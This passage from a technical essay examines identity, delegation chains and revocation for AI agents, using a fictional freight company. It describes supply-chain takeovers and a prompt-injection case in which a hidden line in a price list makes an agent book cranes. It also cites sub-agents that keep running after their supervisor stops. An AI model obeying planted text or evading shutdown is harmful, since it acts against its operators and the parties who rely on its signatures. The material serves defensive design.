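popey identified two domains that attackers had used in this way. The new versions were fake cryptocurrency wallets that stole the codes people typed in. The store flags new publishers, but these accounts had been honest for years. Tarn's did:web identifier would be even easier to take over, because an attacker who had registered the domain could publish a key there without resetting any password.

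Many more accounts have been vulnerable to such attacks than are known to have been attacked. In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) examined 1.63 million packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript. An automated search listed 5,346 maintainers' domains as for sale. After a sample showed that the search was often wrong, the researchers checked every domain by hand and confirmed 2,818. A buyer of those domains could have gained access to 8,494 packages, except where maintainers had protected their accounts with two-factor authentication.

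PyPI, the main registry for Python software, now checks every day for expired domains in its users' email addresses. According to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), a domain typically has a grace period of up to 45 days after it expires. The owner can then recover it for a higher fee for another 30 days, and the registry releases it five days after that. PyPI stops trusting an email address when its domain enters the 30-day period, before a stranger can register it. Between June and August 2025, it stopped trusting over 1,800 addresses. It also requires a second login step for any account active since the start of 2024. This kind of takeover had already happened in 2022, when an attacker bought the domain behind a package called ctx and used it to spread malware, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*.

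PyPI does not try to detect domain sales, because it assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer. But a willing seller can still hand users over to a criminal, who then doesn't have to wait for anything to lapse. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) describes a buyer who acquired a company whose WordPress add-ons had over 20,000 active installations, and then released versions containing a backdoor.

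Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also measured how often a link to a domain outlives the ownership it relied on.

| System | When it checks who controls the domain | Links that outlived the domain's ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central, a registry for Java software | Once | 15% |
| ENS, which gives cryptocurrency wallets readable names, with links stored on the blockchain | Once | 24% |
| Website certificates for newly registered domains | At issue, with most certificates lasting 90 days | About 3% |
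| ENS, with links stored in the domain's own records | At every use | None, by design |

The comparison is rough because the Maven data cover about twenty years and the certificate data cover six months. The figures are also probably too low, because the method detects new registrations but misses sales in which the registration continues. Even so, a port that checked Tarn's domain once and stored the result would repeat the two worst designs in the table.

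On Maven Central, new software continued to appear under 214 publishers' names after someone re-registered the publishers' expired domains. The original publishers may have kept using accounts that still worked. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues did not compare the keys that signed the old and new versions, so these cases show that attackers had an opportunity, but not whether any took it.

Account names have the same weakness as domains. When a GitHub user changes their name or deletes their account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put different code at the old address. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) describes this risk for renamed accounts. The security company VulnCheck found more than 9,000 Go-language repositories exposed by renamed accounts and 6,000 by deleted ones, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of Go module repositories on GitHub are vulnerable to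 attack*. GitHub blocks reuse of a repository's name if users copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before the change. But VulnCheck says Go's tools usually download from a separate cache, so even popular code may fall below that limit. Another security company, Checkmarx, found a way to bypass the block, which left more than 10,000 packages exposed. GitHub has fixed that flaw, but an attacker had already used a similar one to compromise PHP packages with millions of downloads.

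SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that Hugging Face, where AI developers share models, let strangers register the names of deleted accounts. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed that an attacker could use this to run code on Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms.

The evidence is less alarming for the public registry of MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. The registry ties 71.8% of its names to GitHub accounts and the rest to domains, so a stranger could take over a name only by controlling its account or domain. Over 89 days, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recorded 778 occasions when a name vanished and came back, but the content had changed in only 12. The data did not include the publishers' identities, so even in those 12 cases the name may not have changed hands.

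### Identities for sale on ERC-8004

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the standard for registering and reviewing agents on blockchains, makes whoever owns an agent's token the owner of the agent. The advantages are that a company can sell an agent without asking anyone's permission and that the blockchain records the time of the transfer. Selling the keys on a memory stick would leave no such record.

When an agent is transferred, the registry erases its payment address, and the new owner can set another only with a signature from the new wallet, as Xiong and colleagues explain. This prevents customers from continuing to pay the seller by mistake. An earlier draft of the standard lacked this rule. However, the agent keeps all its reviews because the registry files them under its number. The ban on self-review doesn't cover future owners, so a buyer could praise an agent and then buy it.

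In some transfers, a platform was probably setting up agents for its users rather than selling them. Besides the thousands of identities that Nookplot's account transferred, Xiong and colleagues found that the platform Execution Market had transferred 125 of its 194 to 40 addresses. Other platforms keep the tokens in shared contracts. Olas holds 605 this way and UniAgent 1,243, so the operator behind one of those agents could change without any transfer.

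A newer proposal, Ethereum's draft ERC-8217, could also hide sales. It lets the owner of another token, such as a collectible character, control an agent's identity. When that token changes hands, so does control of the agent, but the agent's own ownership record stays the same. A port that monitored only this record would miss the sale, and the rule that erases the payment address would presumably not apply. OpenSea, a marketplace for such tokens, already supports the arrangement, according to a post in the forum thread *ERC-8004*.

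The buyer may not receive the agent that earned the reviews. According to another Ethereum draft, an ordinary token does not carry an agent's model and memory. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) therefore distinguishes protocol identity (the registry entry) from economic identity, and finds that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity on the blockchain.

Suppose Tarn's agent has 400 reviews with an average of 98 out of 100, and ports accept any agent with an average of at least 90. A swindler buys the identity and cheats every port, and each port leaves a score of 20. After *k* false bookings the average is

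(400 × 98 + 20*k*) / (400 + *k*)

The average falls below 90 only with the 46th victim's review. If each false booking earns the swindler €2,000, as in the earlier example, the identity is worth up to €92,000 to them, perhaps more than an honest buyer would pay. If ports counted only reviews written after the transfer, the first victim's review would lower the average to 20.

Ignoring the old reviews would be unfair to an honest buyer who keeps the same software and staff. Those reviews are still some evidence that the agent makes correct bookings, though not that the new owner pays its bills. Ports could show the scores from before and after the transfer separately, and treat the buyer as new when setting its credit limit.

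### Handing over Tarn's agent

Suppose Tarn sells its booking business to a larger haulier, Corran Logistics, effective at noon on Wednesday. On Monday, Tarn's agent reserved a crane at Port Ellery for Thursday. The port needs to be able to show later that Monday's booking was Tarn's and that any booking made on Wednesday afternoon was Corran's. The companies could arrange this as follows.

1. Corran generates new keys for the agent on its own servers and obtains a company credential that covers them. It does not take over Tarn's private keys, because Tarn could keep copies, and nobody could then tell which company had made a signature.
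2. Tarn and Corran both sign a handover notice. It gives their registration numbers, the old and new keys, the exact time of the change, and who will deal with bookings already made. Tarn's signature prevents a stranger from claiming the agent, and Corran's prevents Tarn from passing its obligations to a company that never agreed.
3. The association or issuer behind Tarn's credential checks the sale with both companies, adds its own signature and publishes the notice in a public log, several days before the change. Without this check, a thief with Tarn's company key could sign the agent over to an accomplice.
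4. At noon on Wednesday, Tarn stops the agent and publishes a Merkle root covering every booking it signed. It then retires the old keys, stating that nobody stole them, so that earlier bookings remain good.
5. Corran starts the agent with the new keys. Its first bookings include the hash of the handover notice, so that a port can find it.
6. Tarn removes the old keys from its website and links to the notice. If the sale includes the domain, Tarn transfers it only now, because Corran could otherwise have published keys in Tarn's name before the change.

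If the agent's name uses pre-rotation, Tarn's last key change must also commit to a next key that Corran generated. If the agent has an ERC-8004 identity, Tarn transfers the token after noon and should check the address first. Brickken, a platform that can hold such identities for customers, warns that a transfer is irreversible.

| Booking | What the port can show | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, for a crane on Thursday | Tarn's key, and a place under Tarn's Merkle root | Tarn, unless the port has agreed to accept Corran instead |
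| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | Corran's key and the handover notice | Corran |
| Dated Tuesday, but first seen on Friday | Tarn's old key, but no timestamp and no place under the root | Unclear, so the port should refuse it |

The port should keep its own timestamped copy of Monday's booking, because Tarn could omit an inconvenient booking before computing the root. Someone independent of both companies should also keep the notice, the old public keys and the list of bookings for as long as the law allows claims, because Tarn and its website may shut down soon after the sale.

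Corran has a reason to delay the notice, since it would benefit from Tarn's reputation until ports learned of the sale. Ports could counter this by holding Tarn responsible for the agent's bookings until the notice appears, whatever the companies' contract says. Tarn would then refuse to complete the sale without the notice. English partnership law similarly lets a customer treat a departed partner as still belonging to the firm until the customer has notice of the change.

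A dissolved company has no buyer to sign a notice, and its directors may have lost interest. But if its servers are paid for until December, its agent may keep reserving cranes until then. The liquidator should retire the keys. If the liquidator doesn't know the keys exist, the association that issued the credential can withdraw it when the company register shows the dissolution.

### A person, a role or a company

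Debian ties each key to a person. This works for volunteers, who answer for their own uploads, but it works poorly for a company's agent. If the port knew Tarn's booking agent only through a key signed by Tarn's head of bookings, Ines Valk, the link would break when she left the company. She might also be the only person who could revoke the agent's key, or the domain might be registered to her private email address.

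Tarn could instead tie the key to the role "head of bookings". The binding would then survive her departure, but the port couldn't tell who held the role on a given day unless Tarn kept a dated record. A binding to Tarn itself survives any change of staff and identifies the party that owes the money, but an investigator who wants to know which human approved the agent learns only the company's name.

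These bindings work best together. The port relies on Tarn's key, and Tarn gives Valk a dated credential for her role, which she uses to approve the agent's key. Verifiable legal entity identifiers already allow this kind of credential. When Valk leaves, Tarn revokes her credential and replaces every key she could have copied. Her earlier approvals remain valid, and the port doesn't have to do anything.

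### The price of renewal

All of this assumes that somebody reports the change. Periodic renewal handles cases where nobody does, because a binding expires unless someone confirms it. Debian's clear-out was in effect an accidental renewal, and it removed a quarter of the developers at once because the project had gone so long without one.

Renewing a certificate helps only if someone rechecks the facts behind it. A server that issues five-minute certificates will keep issuing them after Tarn is sold, because it checks who holds the key, not who owns the business. Someone has to look at the company register, confirm who controls the domain and ask a person at Tarn whether the company still operates the agent.

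Suppose a freight association has 300 members and each check costs €100 in staff time.

| Interval between checks | Cost per year | Average time before a check reveals a change |
|---|---|---|
| One year | €30,000 | 6 months |
| Three months | €120,000 | 6 weeks |
| One month | €360,000 | 2 weeks |

Frequent checks also stop more honest members. If 2% forget to reply to each check, annual renewal wrongly stops six hauliers a year and monthly renewal stops 72. Small firms would probably suffer most, since they have nobody whose job is to answer such requests.

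The association could automate some of the checks by looking up every member's domain each day, as PyPI does, and subscribing to notices from company registers where those are offered. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that domains mostly lapse just after an anniversary of their registration, especially the first, so the association could time each member's annual check accordingly. It would still miss the sale if Tarn sold only its booking business and kept its domain and its place in the register. To find out, the association would have to ask Tarn and get an honest answer.

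## Agents that create sub-agents

A freight association can check a company every month, but a sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates or instructs to do part of its task. Suppose Tarn Freight's booking agent creates five of them, each of those creates five more, and this continues for four levels. One task then involves

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780

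sub-agents. If all three hundred copies of the booking agent were busy, Tarn would briefly be running 234,000.

Checking the keys of one task's 780 sub-agents in person would be impractical, since it would take 130 hours at ten minutes a meeting. Social proofs would require 780 posts from Tarn's account on X, and Port Ellery would have to fetch the right one before answering each sub-agent. Tarn could instead add the sub-agents to a Keybase account as devices, but each statement in the account's chain contains the hash of the one before it, so Tarn would have to add them one at a time. Keybase aimed to add a device within a second. At one second each, adding all 780 would take 13 minutes.

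A public log of every sub-agent's key would also reveal a lot about Tarn's business. A rival could count new entries to see how busy Tarn was, and entries that appeared together would show how Tarn divides its work. Keybase had a mild form of this problem with its teams, which can contain subteams. According to Keybase's *Teams*, outsiders cannot see a subteam's name, but they can infer the shape of a company's subteam tree from entries that change at the same time.

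FOKS, Keybase's successor, places entries at random locations, which would hide some of this. Krohn explained in *FOKS* (2026), a lecture, that outsiders who can't read a chain's statements can't tell where its next entry will be. But they could still count new entries, and if only Tarn used the server, all of them would be Tarn's.

If each sub-agent presents its own evidence, Port Ellery doesn't need such a log, only one that covers Tarn's company key and longer-lived agents. PGP and Keybase both let the holder of one key introduce other keys, and these methods partly suit sub-agents.

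### Subkeys, devices and teams

A PGP user's primary key signs each subkey. A signing subkey must also sign the primary key in return, according to IETF's *OpenPGP Signatures and Signed Messages* (2025), so nobody can claim someone else's subkey as their own. A new subkey benefits immediately from introducers' signatures on the primary key. As Debian Wiki's *Using OpenPGP subkeys in Debian development* explains, an owner who keeps the primary key offline can therefore replace a stolen subkey without collecting signatures again.

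Tarn could therefore ask Brack Line, Quill Marine and Oster to sign one primary key, and give each copy of its booking agent a subkey. This would be manageable for three hundred copies but wouldn't work for sub-agents. Creating or revoking a subkey requires the primary key, so Tarn would have to keep that key online, where an intruder could take it. Verifiers would also need the updated certificate, which can take time to reach them. Debian's servers, for example, usually adopt new subkeys only about once a month.

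According to Sequoia PGP, which makes PGP software, a subkey has no user ID of its own, so the port could not tell from the certificate whether a subkey belonged to a price checker or a customs agent. Tarn could mark the subkey for signing, but PGP software has no check for a rule such as "may ask prices but not book". The agents also could not easily build several levels of keys. In *primary key binding signature requirement*, a message to the OpenPGP mailing list, Wussler reported finding no proper way to create subkeys that can certify other keys. Other programs didn't understand the certifications such subkeys made.

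If sub-agents were Keybase devices, they could add others to any depth, but each would have full control of the account. A user's devices also share a per-user key, which they use to sign and decrypt on the user's behalf. As Keybase's *Per-User Keys* explains, revoking a device means generating a new per-user key and encrypting it for every device that remains. If Tarn revoked 780 sub-agents one at a time as they finished, this would take at least

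779 + 778 + … + 1 = 303,810

encryptions. In the 2019 lecture, Krohn warned engineers about hidden costs of this kind, which grow with the square of the number of devices.

Keybase's teams are a closer match. When an administrator of the team tarnfreight creates the subteam tarnfreight.prices, the administrator's client writes one statement in the parent team's chain and another at the start of the subteam's chain. The subteam's statement points to the parent's chain and to the entry that made the signer an administrator, so a client can trace the subteam's authority up to the original team. However, Keybase lets only people with access to a team read its statements, so Port Ellery would have to join Tarn's team to check them. Members can be owners, administrators, writers or readers, and none of these roles covers reserving a crane or spending up to €500.

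Keybase did limit the authority of one kind of software, the restricted bot. In team chats, the bot receives a key derived from the chat's main key and can read only the messages meant for it. Keybase's *Restricted Bots in Chat* explains that an administrator signs the bot's settings when adding it. Tarn needs a similar limit on what a sub-agent may do in its name, and a stranger must be able to check that limit.

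### A chain of grants

Delegation provides such a limit. One key signs a grant that gives limited authority to another key, and the recipient can pass on some of that authority with a further grant. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, distinguishes these grants, which transfer authority within stated bounds, from credentials, which describe their holder. The verifier checks that the ordered chain of grants leads back to a party it already trusts.

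Suppose Port Ellery quotes prices only to hauliers it can identify. Tarn authorises its booking agent to ask for prices and make reservations. The booking agent then creates a price checker, which is allowed only to ask for prices. In the format Larsen and Moghaddam designed for NostrAgent, the two grants would contain roughly the following.

| Field | Tarn's grant to the booking agent | The booking agent's grant to the price checker |
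|---|---|---|
| Signer | Tarn's company key | The booking agent's key |
| Recipient | The booking agent's key | The price checker's key |
| Capabilities | Pricing, booking | Pricing |
| Resources | Port Ellery, Port Marrow | Port Ellery |
| Actions | Read, write | Read |
| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. | Today, 2:05 p.m. |
| Depth | 1, with a maximum of 2 | 2, with a maximum of 2 |
| Parent | Tarn's identity statement | Tarn's grant to the booking agent |

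The price checker signs its request and sends both grants with it. The port's software confirms that the price checker's key signed the request and that the request falls within the price checker's grant. It also confirms that every grant has a valid signature and that nobody has revoked it. Then it works back from the price checker to Tarn and compares each grant with its parent. NostrAgent sets seven conditions:

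1. The grant contains no capability that its parent lacks. Pricing is one of the booking agent's capabilities, so this holds.
2. It contains no resource that its parent lacks.
3. It contains no action that its parent lacks.
4. Its depth does not exceed the maximum. The price checker is already at the maximum of 2, so it cannot delegate any further.
5. It expires no later than its parent.
6. The recipient of the parent grant signed it. The booking agent received Tarn's grant and signed the price checker's.
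7. The chain contains no loop.

Attenuation is the rule that each grant may narrow authority but never widen it. The sixth condition also protects against theft, because a copied grant is useless without the recipient's private key. For the fourth condition, the port should apply the lowest maximum in the chain, since otherwise a sub-agent could write a higher maximum into its own grants.

Larsen and Moghaddam found that checking a grant takes about 15 microseconds, and checking a chain of four takes 62 microseconds. If all 780 sub-agents contacted the port and each sent its full chain, the port would have to check 3,710 grants, which would take less than 60 milliseconds, excluding any time spent fetching data over the network. The port also needs current information about revocations, which it cannot get from the grants.

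The port still has to establish that the first key in the chain belongs to Tarn, for example from a company credential. But that one check covers every sub-agent further down the chain, however briefly it runs. The sub-agents need no PGP introducers or Keybase social proofs of their own.

### Restrictions that disappear

In NostrAgent's conditions, an empty list of resources or actions means "no restriction". Larsen and Moghaddam chose this so that an operator could write a first grant without listing every resource, but they disclose that it leaves a gap. The software compares each grant only with its parent, so an empty list in the middle of a chain removes the restrictions set above it. For example, suppose Tarn has allowed only Port Ellery, and a planning agent stands between the booking agent and the price checker. If the planning agent's grant has an empty list, the price checker's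 grant no longer has to be limited to Port Ellery.

| Grant | Resources | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn to the booking agent | Port Ellery | Start of the chain |
| Booking agent to the planner | Empty list | Passes |
| Planner to the price checker | Port Marrow | Passes, because the planner's list is empty |

The price checker can now act at Port Marrow, which Tarn never allowed. Capabilities don't have this problem, because NostrAgent rejects an empty capability list. Larsen and Moghaddam advise operators to fill in the lists in every grant if they need their restrictions to last. This prevents accidents, but a hijacked agent could leave its list empty on purpose. The port can prevent this by checking the request against every grant in the chain. A request about Port Marrow would then fail at Tarn's own grant.

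Macaroons, a kind of access token from 2014, build this rule into the cryptography. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. If the port holds the secret key *k*, it can issue a token to Tarn's booking agent with the code

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token name)

The agent can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the port:

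*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "prices only")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "until 2:05 p.m.")

The parent agent gives the price checker the token name, both caveats and *t*₂, but not *t*₀ or *t*₁. The price checker can add a third caveat, but it can't remove the time limit, because that would require *t*₁, which nobody can compute from *t*₂. The port recomputes the codes from *k* and checks that the request satisfies every caveat. If a sub-agent adds no caveat about ports, the earlier caveats still apply.

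However, whoever checks a macaroon needs *k*, and anyone with *k* can issue new ones. Port Ellery can issue macaroons to its existing customers, but it couldn't verify one that Tarn had issued under Tarn's own secret. Anyone who copies an ordinary macaroon can also use it, and it doesn't record which agent added which caveat. So although macaroons control access well, they are poor evidence of who passed authority to whom.

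Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures instead. Tarn signs the first block of the token, and each later holder can add a block of restrictions. The port can check the whole token with Tarn's public key. Holders normally sign their blocks with anonymous disposable keys, so an investigator would need other records to identify them. NostrAgent's grants are better here because each one includes the keys of both parties. But Biscuit's rules can express more. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their simple lists can't express conditions that depend on time or on how several facts relate.

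None of these formats ensures that the original grant was sensible. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that match permissions to the meaning of a task, and notes that this choice may depend on a model. If the model grants too much, the cryptography will still stop sub-agents from exceeding the grant, but it won't narrow it.

### One budget and many sub-agents

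Attenuation limits each sub-agent's authority but not their combined authority. Suppose Tarn's booking agent may spend €10,000 and lets each of five sub-agents spend up to €10,000. No grant exceeds the booking agent's own limit, yet together the five can spend €50,000. If every agent in the four-level tree did the same, the 780 sub-agents could spend €7.8 million.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, analyse this problem for agents that replace themselves with modified versions. An agent with a budget of 100 produces two successors, each inherits the full grant, and the pair can spend 200. They argue that a fork should divide authority instead of copying it. If the parent's budget is *b* and it has already spent *x*, its children's budgets must satisfy

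*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *b* − *x*

Their system records these shares in a ledger, which shuts out the parent and activates the children in one step, so that a crash can't leave both with the same money. Restoring an old version of an agent doesn't restore the money it has spent. The system made the expected decision in all 32 of their test scenarios. But it controls only actions that pass through its checkpoints, so an agent with another way to pay could avoid it.

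Port Ellery can't enforce Tarn's total from a chain of grants, because the chain doesn't show what the other 779 sub-agents have spent elsewhere. Tarn could route all payments through one account with a €10,000 limit. This is simpler than dividing the money in advance, and no sub-agent would run out while another had funds to spare. But every purchase would then need an online check, whereas the port can verify the grants by itself.

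### Revoking a whole branch

A chain of grants makes it easy to withdraw authority from many sub-agents at once. If Tarn revokes its grant to the booking agent, any verifier that has received the revocation will refuse requests whose chain runs through that grant, so one statement covers all 780. PGP has a simpler version of this rule, in which revoking the primary key revokes every subkey, according to Debian Wiki's *Offline master key*.

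But revocation doesn't stop the sub-agents' software. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running unsupervised after their supervising agent is shut down. They recommend passing the stop signal down to the sub-agents and having agents recheck their authority before every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handover.

Work that a sub-agent has already handed over is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that has placed a message in another company's queue and made a provisional reservation. The operator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local program exit, but a remote worker can still take the message from the queue and complete the reservation.

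They tested this with a simulated action that was already scheduled when the operator tried to stop it. In two runs with only a cancellation and one with only a revocation, the system still carried out the action. It refused when the operator had also placed a barrier at the point where the action takes effect. These few demonstrations on a test system show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Port Ellery could install such a barrier by checking for revocations both when it receives the request and when it assigns the crane.

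Zhu and Wang also have the system report "indeterminate" when it can't confirm that all the old work has ended. A timeout doesn't count as success. This rule would be useful for Tarn, since a remote server that doesn't respond may still have the queue.

### Sub-agents with several parents

A sub-agent may receive authority from more than one agent. Suppose Tarn's head office authorises a booking agent and a billing agent. Both delegate to the same document agent, which delegates to a translation agent. If Tarn withdraws the booking agent's grant to the document agent, a rule that revokes everything below that grant will stop both the document agent and the translation agent, even though the billing agent is still authorised to use them.

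Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent keep its authority as long as at least one unrevoked chain of grants connects it to a trusted root. Let *G* be the whole network of grants and reach(*G*) the agents that such a chain connects to a root. Withdrawing grant *e* then affects

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

which means the agents that had authority before and have none afterwards.

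| Withdrawn grant | Agents stopped by revoking everything below | Agents stopped by VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Booking agent to document agent | Document agent, translator | None |
| Billing agent to document agent | Document agent, translator | None |
| Both | Document agent, translator | Document agent, translator |

In the last row, software that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combines the results will wrongly stop no agents, because each withdrawal on its own leaves an alternative grant in place. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on sets of two to four withdrawals in random networks, and in about 21% of cases it left some agents with authority they should have lost. Tarn might withdraw dozens of grants together after a theft, so its software would have to calculate their joint effect.

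Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of agent workflow and input 20 times each, using LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 320 test withdrawals, the affected agent had another parent. VERA always preserved the agent, whereas revoking everything below the grant always stopped it. Both outcomes follow from the rules, so they mainly confirm that the software implements the rules correctly. Agents shared a sub-agent in 13 of the 25 combinations, which is a more informative result. Liu and colleagues designed these workflows themselves, but 31 of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted from other people's applications also contained a step with several parents.

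Cascades that stop at a company's boundary also did badly. In the LangGraph data, 880 withdrawals should have removed authority from an agent at another company, and a cascade limited to the first company missed that agent every time. An outsider can verify the correct result by checking a proof, which took 46 milliseconds for a network of 200 agents and 464 for one of 2,000. The port would do this once per revocation, not once per request.

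VERA doesn't distribute revocations, so the port may act on an outdated version of the network. VERA's rule also works only for grants that are alternatives to each other. If Tarn required both the booking agent and the billing agent to approve a large payment, losing either should be enough to block it.

When Tarn withdraws the booking agent's grant, the document agent might still have an unfinished job from the booking agent. It could use its remaining authority from the billing agent to finish that job. Zhu and Wang therefore record which authority each job depends on. A shared agent may continue a job only if another current grant is sufficient for it, and the system must record the switch. The port could similarly require each request to identify the chain it relies on.

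### Sub-agents from another operator

Tarn's agent may hire a sub-agent instead of creating one. Suppose it authorises a customs agent run by the broker Oster to file the forms for the forty containers. Tarn decides how much authority to pass on, but Oster chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and keeps the private key. If the customs agent files a false form, investigators will need records from both companies.

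Saavedra Martinez holds that the delegator is accountable for signing the grant and the delegate for using it. This is a design principle, and a court may divide liability differently.

The grant identifies the customs agent's key but not necessarily Oster, so the port needs separate evidence linking the key to Oster, such as a company credential that covers it. The port should also require Oster's signature, because otherwise Tarn could name Oster's agent in a grant that Oster never accepted. In VERA, a grant takes effect only after the operator giving it signs it and the operator receiving it adds it to a signed list of accepted grants. Liu and colleagues also use this list to stop anyone from making a live agent look revoked by leaving out one of its parents.

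Oster might pass the work on to a subcontractor that Tarn has never heard of. Tarn can prevent this by setting the maximum depth. If it wants to allow only subcontractors it has chosen, it needs a condition that every recipient belong to an approved company, but NostrAgent's seven conditions don't include one. Port Ellery would also be able to see from the chain which subcontractors Tarn uses, which Tarn may consider confidential.

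Oster can still learn confidential information when its agent's permissions are limited. The agent needs the cargo list, and no signature can stop Oster from keeping a copy. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include permission to send it to someone else. Tarn therefore has to decide separately which information its agents may give to a hired sub-agent, and rely on its contract with Oster to restrict what Oster does with that information.

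### Copies and hidden sub-agents

A chain of grants identifies keys, so it cannot distinguish two programs that use the same one. If the price checker made ten copies of itself and its private key, every copy would pass all seven conditions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of telling one agent from thousands with an identical structure, and proposes adding a fingerprint of the model and a record of its behaviour to the agent's identity. These could help the port notice that somebody has replaced the model behind a key. But exact copies would have the same model fingerprint and probably behave alike, so each copy still needs its own key.

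Tarn could keep each private key in hardware that prevents it from being copied. A program that copied itself would then have to ask for a new key and a new grant. The port could also require programs to number the requests they sign with each key. If two different requests had the same key and number, two programs would probably be sharing that key, although copies that coordinated their numbers would escape detection.

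Other sub-agents may have no grant at all. The booking agent might start ten helpers, collect their answers and sign the final booking itself. The port would see one valid grant from Tarn and a signature by the agent that received it. That may be enough for the port to bill Tarn. But if a helper had chosen the wrong terminal, Tarn couldn't tell from the chain which helper it was, or even that it existed. A helper could also log in to the port's website with a stored password and leave no signature.

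The port can refuse unsigned requests, but it can't see what happens inside Tarn. Tarn has to control which programs its agents may start and what those programs may connect to, and keep its own log of those programs. If the agents run on rented servers, the servers' owner may have a better record than Tarn.

### Authority without understanding

A sub-agent with a valid grant can still do the wrong job. Suppose the booking agent asks for the cost of unloading forty containers, but the price checker asks the port about four. The port verifies both grants and returns a correct price for four. The chain of grants proves that Tarn passed authority to the booking agent, which passed some of it to the price checker, but not that the price checker understood the task or followed its instructions.

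The task may also change after the booking agent signs the grant. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan. If the booking agent switches from Thursday to Friday but doesn't revoke the earlier grant, a sub-agent may still reserve a crane for Thursday with valid authority. Short expiry times reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a sub-agent can make a reservation in a second.

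Tarn could include a hash of the sub-agent's instructions in each grant and keep the instructions themselves. After a mistake, an investigator could then check whether the booking agent had written "forty" or "four", which would often be enough to locate the error. The record would help less if the booking agent had written "the usual containers" and the two agents had interpreted that phrase differently.

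## What a valid signature shows about who is responsible

A company credential and an unbroken chain of grants can show that the key that signed a booking belongs to Tarn Freight and that Tarn allowed the key's holder to make bookings. If the forty containers never arrive, Port Ellery will present the signed booking as proof that Tarn ordered the crane. Tarn may deny ordering it, and that denial could be true.

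The signature rules out everyone without access to Tarn's key, but it doesn't help the port choose between those who have access. Tarn's agent and a thief with a copy of the key both produce valid signatures every time, so

P(thief | valid signature) / P(agent | valid signature) = P(thief) / P(agent)

where the right-hand side is the ratio among bookings made with the key. If thieves make one in a thousand of those bookings, the chance of a thief is still one in a thousand after the port has checked the signature. Other evidence can change it. If requests to send the invoice to a new address are fifty times as common in thieves' bookings as in Tarn's, such a request raises the chance to about 5%.

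### Five explanations for one booking

| What happened | Who or what chose the booking | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the key | The thief | Records of which machine made the signature |
| A hostile message misled Tarn's agent | Whoever wrote the message | The text the agent read before booking |
| Someone changed the agent's code or model | The changed program | Proof of which program ran |
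| Another program at Tarn used the same key | That program | A separate key or log for each program |
| Tarn's agent made the booking, and Tarn falsely reports a theft | Tarn's agent | Timestamps and logs that Tarn can't alter |

Agents driven by language models are especially prone to the second case. A model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an order. A swindler could hide "also reserve two cranes for Friday" in a price list. Tarn's agent would read the list, reserve the cranes and sign the reservation with its own key, using authority that Tarn gave it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, cites recorded tests in which two kinds of planted text misled unprotected agents in every trial.

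Improving the signature would not help here. Otsuka and colleagues observe that current credentials authenticate the container (the running process), not the model, its instructions or what it is about to do. Tarn could require a person to approve large bookings with a separate key. That person would have to see the booking itself, because a misled agent may also summarize it misleadingly.

If several programs share a key, the port can still send Tarn the bill, but Tarn can't tell which program to repair.

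### Keys that cannot leave the machine

Tarn can make theft harder by keeping the private key in a security chip, which signs messages on request but never releases the key. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide agent registry built on such chips. The manufacturer certifies a key inside each chip, and a registrar checks the certificate before issuing an identity. Agents without a chip can join at a lower level of trust. Drake submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual, and this version expired in November 2026.

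A thief can't copy a key out of a chip, so they can use it only while connected to Tarn's machine, and Tarn can stop them by disconnecting the machine. Until then, the thief can have the chip sign anything, as can an agent that has been misled. Drake deliberately leaves agents' behaviour for others to deal with, comparing the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department".

Attestation also reports which software is running. The chip records a hash of each program as it loads and signs the hashes together with a fresh random number from the verifier. Port Ellery can then compare the hashes with those of software it accepts. Companies already do something similar on their own servers with SPIRE, a program that issues short-lived certificates to other programs. Otsuka and colleagues explain that SPIRE first checks details such as the requesting program's user account and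 the hash of its software package, so a rogue program on the same server can't get the booking agent's certificate just by requesting it.

These checks would not detect the hostile price list, because it changes what the agent reads, not the software that loaded. Attestation of Tarn's server also doesn't cover a language model that runs on a supplier's computers, as most agents' models do. Because Tarn owns the server, it has more opportunity than any thief to tamper with the chip.

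### BAID's proofs of person, code and execution

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system meant to prove much more without special hardware. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces such a proof for the run.

The user first passes an identity check and registers the agent on a blockchain. The agent's ID combines hashes of its program and configuration with the user's ID and a readable name. When the agent works for the user, BAID makes proofs in three stages:

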